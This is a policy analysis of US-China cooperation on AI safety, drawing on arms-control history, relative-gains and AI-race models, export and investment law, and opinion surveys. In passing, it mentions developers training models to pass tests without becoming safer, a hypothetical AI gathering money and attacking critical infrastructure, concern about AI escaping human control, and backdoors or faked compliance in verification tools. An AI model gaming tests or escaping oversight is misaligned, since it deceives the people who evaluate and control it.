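Washington and Beijing have done much less to limit their own arsenals. In June 1998 Clinton and Jiang agreed not to target nuclear weapons at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and either could have retargeted its weapons within minutes.

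American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, the first in almost five years. The Americans suggested modest steps, including advance notice of missile launches, but China offered little in response. It suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later, it still gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. China chose to take this precaution without accepting an obligation to give notice of launches. In November 2024, Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but it did not reduce either arsenal.

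The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Beijing refuses because China has roughly 600 warheads in total, while the United States has about 5,200 and Russia about 5,450. Freezing all three arsenals would leave the United States with almost nine times as many as China. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China build many more. Either limit would require one side to accept what it considers a bad bargain.

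Inspections would also be riskier for China. A smaller arsenal depends more on hiding its weapons, so information about their location is more useful to an attacker. For similar reasons, Beijing might resist limits on AI that froze an American lead, or inspections that showed how far behind Chinese developers were.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985 and the five NPT nuclear powers endorsed in January 2022. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms reductions or treaty negotiations. Lotz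 (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, notes that the declaration also covered UN reform, fuel production and the legal immunity of state officials. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

The declaration is still a small change for China, which has long avoided three-way arms talks. China was probably able to agree because a dialogue about risks does not require it to reveal or give up any weapons. The first evidence that the promise matters would be a date for the talks and the appointment of officials with authority to conduct them.

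### Why other countries were easier to restrain

The NPT helps explain why the United States and China have found it easier to restrain other countries than each other. It lets both keep nuclear weapons while almost everyone else promises not to acquire them, so each gains when the treaty holds. *Accomplishments of U.S.-China Summit* (1997), a White House fact sheet on that October's summit, described a common interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction away from "rogue states and terrorists". Removing weapons-grade fuel from Ghana did not change the balance between Washington and Beijing. The IAEA could also check compliance, so neither country had to open its own weapons sites to the other.

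But this cooperation depended on what each country wanted from the third country involved. China gave up nuclear sales to Iran more readily than its support for Pakistan, and it became less willing to punish North Korea as its relations with the United States worsened. According to Yuan, China also linked its promises on missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan.

The test ban shows that rivals can sometimes limit themselves too. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China only 45 or 46, so a ban preserves an American advantage in knowledge. China signed anyway, after finishing the tests it most wanted, and has announced none since. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out very small tests, an accusation Hecker treats as unconfirmed. Instruments around the world can detect larger explosions, so China would struggle to hide the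 tests that would help it most.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the work in Ghana and Nigeria is keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals. Neither government has an ally like Pakistan to protect among these groups, although both have used hackers whose tools could spread. They would have to start without an inspection agency like the IAEA. Uranium is also scarce and easy to measure, and China could take it back, whereas neither government could take back an AI model once it had been downloaded.

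## How the label affects cooperation through incentives, law and public opinion

How each government classifies the other could affect AI cooperation even if the danger stays the same. An official who regards China as an adversary will worry more about what China gains from a deal. If Congress writes that judgement into law, an American agency may be unable to take part. Voters who see China as an enemy may also punish a president for signing. Sceptics argue that governments follow their interests and choose the labels afterwards.

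### How much the other side's gain matters

Many scholars in the 1980s thought that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states, and that international institutions could help by exposing it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, published in 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco replied that states also worry about relative gains, meaning what one side gains from a deal compared with what the other gains. A partner that profits more today may be a stronger opponent later. Grieco put this worry into a formula:

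U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from the deal, W is what its partner gains, and U is how much the state values the deal overall. The number k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. Grieco expected k to always be above zero, and to be higher with a long-standing adversary than with an ally.

Suppose a joint programme for testing AI models would bring the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 5. If k is 0.5, the programme is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the United States, which accepts. If the American view of China changes and k rises to 2, the same programme is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the United States refuses. The decision changes at k = 1.5, where the programme is worth zero.

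Rearranging the formula shows that a hostile government will agree if its own gain is at least k/(1 + k) of its partner's. At k = 0.5 Washington needs to gain a third as much as China, and at k = 2 it needs two-thirds as much. However large k becomes, Washington never needs more than an equal gain, so under this formula hostility makes the terms stricter but does not rule out agreement. China could make the testing programme acceptable to Washington by giving the United States slightly more than 0.2 of its own 5 points, perhaps by paying more of the cost.

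When the gains are equal, W − V is zero and k has no effect. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill people in both countries may benefit them about equally, but the costs of prevention often differ. Suppose a limit on a dangerous kind of training spares each country an expected loss of 10. The United States, which is ahead, gives up advantages worth 6, while China gives up only 1. The net gains are then 4 and 9, and the United States refuses once k exceeds 0.8. It would reject this limit at a lower level of hostility than it would the testing programme, even though the limit prevents a catastrophe.

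The size of the danger can change this result. If each country avoids an expected loss of 1,000 at the same costs, the net gains are 994 and 999, and k would have to reach almost 200 before Washington refused. The formula therefore supports cooperation on catastrophes mainly for officials who already believe the danger is very large, while the others will argue about how to split the costs.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula didn't match his words. Grieco wrote that a state would turn down large gains if its partner gained more. But under his formula, a state with k = 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected what would happen without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains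 far more. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could destroy both the US and China, because a destroyed state has no relative position to protect.

### Where the worry comes from

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, although k in Grieco's formula can look like a measure of dislike. In his model, states want only their own gains, but one of them may be able to turn an advantage into a successful attack. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make attacking tempting, they can't sustain a deal that would give either side that chance. If the losses would be too high, they can cooperate despite unequal gains.

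This makes k depend on the subject of the deal. The United States can let China earn more from selling toys, because toy profits add little to what China could do in a war. A training method that makes AI better at finding flaws in military software could add much more. On this view, the word "adversary" is a poor guide to what Washington should share, and officials should ask what China could do with each gain.

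Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are only two competitors. Adding a third country to the testing example shows why. Suppose it competes with both the United States and China and gains nothing from the programme. The United States falls 2 points behind China but moves 3 points ahead of the third country, so on average its position improves. If it refused to take part, it would avoid falling behind China but give up its gain on the third country.

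This reassuring result applies poorly to AI. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, so the contest is close to the two-sided case. Preventing a catastrophe also benefits countries that did nothing to help. If the third country gains 5 from the avoided disaster, the United States is 2 points behind both of the others. A research summary in the European Commission's CORDIS database makes the related argument that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute.

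Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the dispute in a joint exchange. Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions excluded the hard cases and that Powell had left out other reasons why states worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof. In all three models, a state can refuse a deal that would benefit both sides, but the three scholars still disagreed about how often this happens.

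### When developers race

The formula describes a choice about one deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when there is no deal and several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

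A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins safely if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that there would be no day after tomorrow if China won implies an enmity close to 1.

In the simplest case, two teams compete, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Suppose both have chosen safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

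- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ.
- The cut also makes a victory riskier by ε. The team wins half the time, so it expects to lose ε/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain from a change equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(2e). If this value is more than 1, both teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. If μ is only 0.5, so that skill matters less relative to shortcuts, the chance of disaster is 75 percent at full enmity and 50 percent at half.

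In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought this ignorance was realistic because researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test their own models, so a second case, in which each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, probably fits better. Each team then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 at full enmity and about 0.53 at half enmity. The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

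| Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, but how much safer depends heavily on what the teams know. Halving enmity eliminates the danger in the first column but reduces it by only 11 points in the second, the column most like secretive competition between two countries. Anyone who cites this model to show that friendlier relations would make AI safe is probably relying on the most favourable case.

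The model also suggests that enemies have the most to gain from a safety agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected score in the race. At full enmity in the first case, that score is 0.25 points. If both teams took every precaution, each would still win half the time, and its expected score would be 0.5. But each would be tempted to cut safety to get ahead, so the agreement would need verification. At half enmity the teams take every precaution anyway, so an agreement would add nothing.

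The model leaves out agreements, inspections and regulators. It treats the United States and China as single teams, although American companies also race each other. It gives every team the same level of enmity, which stays fixed throughout the race. It also takes the race as given, whereas *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too.

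Later research fills some of these gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams race over many rounds, and a team that ignores safety may be caught and earn nothing from its product. Inspectors or whistleblowers could therefore discourage shortcuts without making the teams any friendlier. The results on secrecy conflict. The 2013 paper found ignorance of capabilities safest, but Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two developers to hold back together. Ignorance can make a race safer when nobody expects an agreement, but developers who want to keep to an agreed pace need to see what the other is doing.

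In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. If developers behave the same way, an American policy of extending the lead could make Chinese companies less careful, whatever the two governments call each other. But players in an experiment risk very little, so managers of a real laboratory might be more cautious.

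### What American law forbids

The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries includes China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The list grew out of an order Trump signed in 2019 about foreign technology in American networks. The department can block purchases of information technology from companies under a listed government's control or jurisdiction, though a listing alone bans nothing. In January 2025 the department used this power against Chinese software and hardware in internet-connected cars, and it could try to do the same with Chinese AI models.

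Other rules use closely related lists of countries. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in or forming joint ventures with Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling or licensing health records on more than 10,000 people to Chinese buyers, even with the names removed. Neither rule mentions safety research, but a joint venture to test medical AI could violate both.

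The broadest ban on official cooperation, the Wolf Amendment, began as a space policy. Congress first passed it in 2011 and has kept renewing it in annual spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. Exceptions require clearance involving Congress and the FBI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA’s Research Security* (2026).

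This matters for AI because OSTP helps set the president's AI policy. Its director, Michael Kratsios, wrote the April memo accusing Chinese entities of copying American models. In May 2011, within weeks of the ban, President Obama's science adviser tested it by meeting Chinese officials in Washington. The Justice Department said Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. Congress's auditors disagreed, finding that OSTP broke the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Congress then cut the office's budget by roughly a third.

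The ban does not cover the State, Treasury or Commerce departments, so a president can assign AI talks with China to one of them. But the office with scientists close to the president risks breaking the law if it helps. A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), would make the ban a standalone law and extend it to the National Space Council.

Export law can also apply inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person has permanent residence or similar protection. An American chip designer may therefore need a licence before showing certain designs to a Chinese colleague. Published information and most university research intended for publication are exempt, so American and Chinese scientists can write a paper together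 on how to test a model. But a company that wants to show Chinese engineers its unpublished methods needs to check whether it needs a licence.

The check is stricter for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, because sending them even fairly ordinary technology can require a licence. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is on the list. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite a finding by the US standards agency that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. American testers can download and examine that model. They would need to be more careful about sending Zhipu unpublished advice on making it safer, even though Americans would benefit if the company followed the advice.

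### What remains lawful but discouraged

The United States and China signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation in January 1979 and renewed it for decades. It lapsed in August 2024. That December the two governments extended it for five years, but limited it to basic research between government agencies and excluded AI and other critical technologies. The renewal did not outlaw joint AI research, but American agencies could no longer use the agreement to support it, so scientists who want to do such research have less official backing and have to justify it more.

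Businesses face similar discouragement. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant, which runs on computers in the United States, handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed, and noted that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer.

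The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion helping carriers to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They had acknowledged, in a letter quoted in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), that companies may have good commercial reasons to choose the models. Even without a ban, a company has a reason to choose a more expensive American model, because using a Chinese one could lead to document requests and public criticism.

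Some of the security concerns are sound. The report says anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model. But this danger exists because the model is public, and criminals could still download it if American businesses avoided it. The recommendation would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers more than it would reduce misuse.

Members of Congress have proposed both milder and harsher measures. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban Americans from AI research and development with a wide range of Chinese institutions, including universities, and so prohibit much of the cooperation that the law now only discourages.

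Institutions sometimes go further than the law requires. In 2013 the organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese scientists, citing the restrictions. Frank Wolf, the congressman who wrote the amendment, told NASA that it had misread the law, which did not cover individual researchers. NASA then let the Chinese scientists apply.

Fear of investigation has a wider effect. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, mostly in early 2022, after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage had led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. The survey doesn't show how many projects the scientists abandoned, but people who feel this way are unlikely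 to volunteer for an AI project with Beijing.

The restrictions have not stopped collaboration altogether. Fifteen years after Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) examined NASA-supported work involving Chinese institutions, some of them connected to China's defence industry, and raised many objections.

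### China's restrictions

China's laws also limit what its scientists can share, although it has no comparable public list of adversary states. The 2021 Data Security Law requires government approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Companies also have to pass a security review before sending "important data" abroad. The counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define those interests closely. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably worry that the law covered a list of its models' weaknesses.

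A 2021 Chinese rule on software flaws bears more directly on AI safety. Companies must report flaws in their network products to the government within two days of learning of them. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If the rule covers AI models, a Chinese researcher could warn OpenAI about an unpublished weakness in its model but could not tell an American testing institute. The rule predates ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether it covers prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

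China also restricts exports of some AI technology, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses. The House chairmen's report adds that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. American officials worry most about the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Even if an American laboratory trusts a Chinese colleague, it may still have to assume that the colleague must hand over to the state whatever the laboratory shares.

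### What people in each country think

Most Americans choose a label close to "rival". Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) asked 8,512 adults in January 2026 whether they thought of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Sixty percent chose competitor, 28 percent enemy and 10 percent partner. The share choosing enemy had fallen from 42 percent in 2024.

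Whether Americans call China an enemy varies widely by party and age. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that 44 percent of Republicans did so, compared with 14 percent of Democrats. The figure was 55 percent among Republicans aged 50 and over and 32 percent among younger Republicans. A Republican president who makes an agreement with Beijing therefore risks more opposition from older voters in his own party than from Democrats.

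The label Americans choose for China can change quickly. Between January and spring 2022, the share who called China an enemy fell from 35 to 25 percent, and a year later it was 38 percent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in those first few months may have made China look less threatening by comparison. Washington had not become friendlier to Beijing over the same period. Pew conducted all its 2026 interviews before the Beijing summit in May, so they can't show whether the language of "strategic stability" changed anyone's mind.

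It is harder to tell what Americans would give up for safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows strong support for staying ahead. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. These results can be consistent, since people may value leadership but rank it below safety. Neither survey included a question about an agreement with Beijing. A survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that most Americans were wary of sharing technology with China. But even the respondents it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55 to 24 percent.

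Evidence from China is thinner, and some respondents may hesitate to contradict their government. A survey of Chinese students reported by the Jamestown Foundation found that they leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation between the two countries, but rated misaligned AI as the least likely of the causes of human extinction they considered. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. The American and Chinese governments matter most for an AI agreement, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

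Ordinary people also seem to care about relative gains. Schweinberger (2022) reported parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on economic cooperation between the two countries. The results supported the prediction that people in the declining power would be more critical of cooperation than people in the rising one, because they would worry more about unequal gains. If the pattern holds for AI, American support for joint work could weaken as Chinese models catch up.

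GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the most direct experiment on AI, a 2018 survey of about 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Researchers then randomly assigned some to read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk's warning that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined a similar warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for all humanity.

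All the participants then said how far they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI even if it worsened the race, and working hard to cooperate with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other (a correlation of −0.05).

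This result suggests that a president could win the same voters' support for both policies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of labels, because even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race. A better test would tell some participants that China is a partner, others that it is a competitor and the rest that it is an enemy, and then ask them all about the same AI agreement.

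### Do labels matter, or only interests?

The argument that the label has little effect on cooperation is strongest for decisions by presidents. The US held AI talks with China in 2024 while calling China its foremost competitor, and China's place on the foreign-adversary list did not stop the Trump administration from considering sales of H200 chips to Chinese buyers. Powell's model offers an explanation, because leaders in the model respond to what the other side could do with its gains and need no general opinion of that side.

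Officials rarely know what the other side would do, and a label helps them guess. David Rousseau found in *Motivations for choice* (2002) that people's concern about relative gains, meaning who gains more from a deal, varied with their own beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the situation. This is evidence that people can find an unequal deal acceptable with one partner but not with another. But the study was of individuals, and a government has analysts and rival departments who may correct a first impression.

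The effect of a label is easier to separate from the effect of interests when the label changes and the interests do not. In May 2019, for example, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, then told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers of scientific papers. Chinese scientists protested, the department clarified that the rules did not require this, and the society reversed its decision within days. Neither country's interest in reviewing papers had changed, but uncertainty about what the listing meant was enough to stop lawful work.

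Labels also affect which proposals get through Washington. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Lobbyists who do this are pursuing their own interests, but the tactic works only because members of Congress respond to the word.

Labels seem to affect leaders least, because leaders can set them aside when a deal is valuable enough. They seem to most affect scientists, company lawyers and junior officials, who risk their careers if they guess wrong about the rules and on whom most AI safety work depends. A president can agree at a summit to exchange testing methods, but the engineers who would carry out the exchange will first ask their lawyers whether they are allowed to.

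## Which AI safety work rivals can share without strengthening each other

Even when lawyers approve an exchange of AI safety methods, someone has to judge what the other country could do with those methods. Many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, so a government that shares one may improve its rival's products or weapons.

### Why safety methods are often dual-use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety work that also makes models more useful. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. The model becomes less likely to explain how to make a bomb, but it also gets better at following instructions, which helped turn language models into products people wanted. The method works whatever the raters prefer, so a developer could use it to teach a model Communist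 Party ideology, as RAND's commentary points out.

Other methods are dual-use in less obvious ways. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks can become a training exercise if a developer rewards the model for passing it. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases given engineers ideas for more efficient designs. Those designs were no safer, but they helped developers who had few chips, as many Chinese developers do.

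RAND also warns that "seatbelts and brakes" can encourage people to drive faster. If the Chinese military trusted its AI more, it might use that AI for more important jobs, where a system that was only slightly safer could cause a worse accident.

Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That argument applies only to methods that are still secret. American researchers published the main ideas behind RLHF years ago, and Chinese developers already use it.

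Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share work that adds much safety and little capability. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure in advance what a discovery about a model's inner workings will later lead to. A developer can measure only more direct effects, such as how a change to a model affects how often it gives harmful answers and how well it writes software. When a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

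### Four risks and four kinds of work

The most systematic comparison comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four risks of working with a rival:

- The work may advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may reveal secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate the damage from an AI cyberattack, for example, may need to know the weak points of a country's power grid.
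- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judged four areas of safety work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
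| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since a country may push for a standard that favours its own companies.

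Verification research develops ways to check a claim, for instance that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. The checker only has to confirm or reject the claim, so the two sides can agree in advance on what it will reveal. Bucknall and his co-authors compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. (The United States and Russia have both since left that treaty, so a careful technical design does not protect an agreement from politics.)

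Verification has two larger risks. Inspectors in a data centre may notice its security arrangements, and a rival that helps design the checking system could hide a flaw in it that lets the rival fake compliance. Developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second risk.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier to share because testers have to draw out the model's best performance. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also reveal specialist knowledge. Shared infrastructure includes computers, which a partner could use for safety research or to build something harmful.

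These ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues, not measurements, and they cover only risks, not benefits. The good rating for verification applies to research on checking methods, and letting a rival's inspectors into a working data centre would be a much bigger step. Washington and Beijing have chosen one of the harder areas. Their new AI dialogue is meant to include sharing testing methods, The Straits Times reported in November.

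### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

An exchange also needs a subject that both sides take seriously. Saad Siddiqui, who co-led the work on the four risks, looked for such subjects with another group of researchers in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They read 44 laws, standards, company papers and other documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

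They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the AI they are dealing with. They also found strong agreement on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and model registration, and weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on computing power and data.

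The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities hides an important difference between the two countries. US officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon than the internet would. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard in 2024, then removed it from a later draft. The Chinese documents contain some concern about AI escaping human control, but the American documents contain much more.

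Both countries worried about the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials discuss how to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists, and which dangerous abilities to test for. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies.

The study is now dated. It uses documents collected in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese testing has also changed since then, as the Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 assessment of extreme risks shows. The findings are therefore better evidence of how officials in each country tend to describe a danger than of what either government would agree to today.

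### Six forms of cooperation, ranked by trust

Cooperation on the same subject can require very different amounts of trust, depending on what the two sides do together. The table ranks six forms of cooperation by how much trust they require, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement based on the risks above and on past agreements.

| Form | What each side discloses | What the other could abuse | Who could do it |
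|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What it counts as an incident or a dangerous ability | Vague wording that excuses its own conduct | Allies, rivals and adversaries |
| Incident warnings | That something has failed, and roughly how | Knowledge of a weakness; false or late warnings | Allies and rivals; adversaries if both fear escalation |
| Exchange of test methods | How it looks for a danger | Using the test to build the dangerous ability | Allies and rivals; adversaries for general methods |
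| Parallel testing | How its own models performed | Knowledge of who is ahead; false results | Allies; rivals for models already released |
| Joint research | Expertise, code and perhaps computers | Copied know-how; hidden flaws | Allies; rivals on basic research they intend to publish |
| Verified limits | Data centres, chips or training records | Spying, sabotage or secret cheating | Any of them if checking works, but it is not yet reliable for AI |

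**Shared definitions** come first because the other forms depend on them. Suppose Washington counts the theft of a model as an incident and Beijing counts only malfunctions. If thieves then stole a Chinese model and Beijing gave no warning, the Americans would think it had broken its word. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. They base it on the two militaries' maritime safety talks, which were regular and narrow in scope, though China has suspended them before.

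**Incident warnings** reveal a failure to a rival, but staying silent may be worse. Lawfare describes a scenario in which an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military might want to tell Chinese forces that it did not intend the drone's actions. In a second scenario, China learns that an AI built in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure, and the US and China have only minutes to respond.

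The receiving government can't be sure that a warning is true, since a real attacker might also call its attack an accident. It may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written by a former US diplomat, cites the balloon incident to warn that governments can set up a channel and then not use it. The channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 will face the same problem.

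**Exchanging test methods** should be the main task of the official talks, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Like Sheehan, they want experts to share what they have learned without bargaining. RAND is more cautious and advises avoiding technical subjects.

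The United States could learn from China too. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still debating. Sheehan adds that conversations about AI safety show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. American officials can tell whether their Chinese counterparts understand the tests even if they don't trust their promises.

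In **parallel testing**, each country runs an agreed test on its own models, and the countries compare results. American and British government institutes went further in 2024 by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The US is unlikely to give China that kind of access to an unreleased American model. Comparing results instead would show each country how far ahead or behind it was, and a developer could train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

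**Joint research** already takes place in universities. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, according to Bucknall and his co-authors, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) want to bring more scientists into unofficial talks. They work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and propose that its Cooperative Monitoring Center help run them. As with the later nuclear locks, officials can't easily control what a partner learns, because people who work side by side pass on unwritten know-how.

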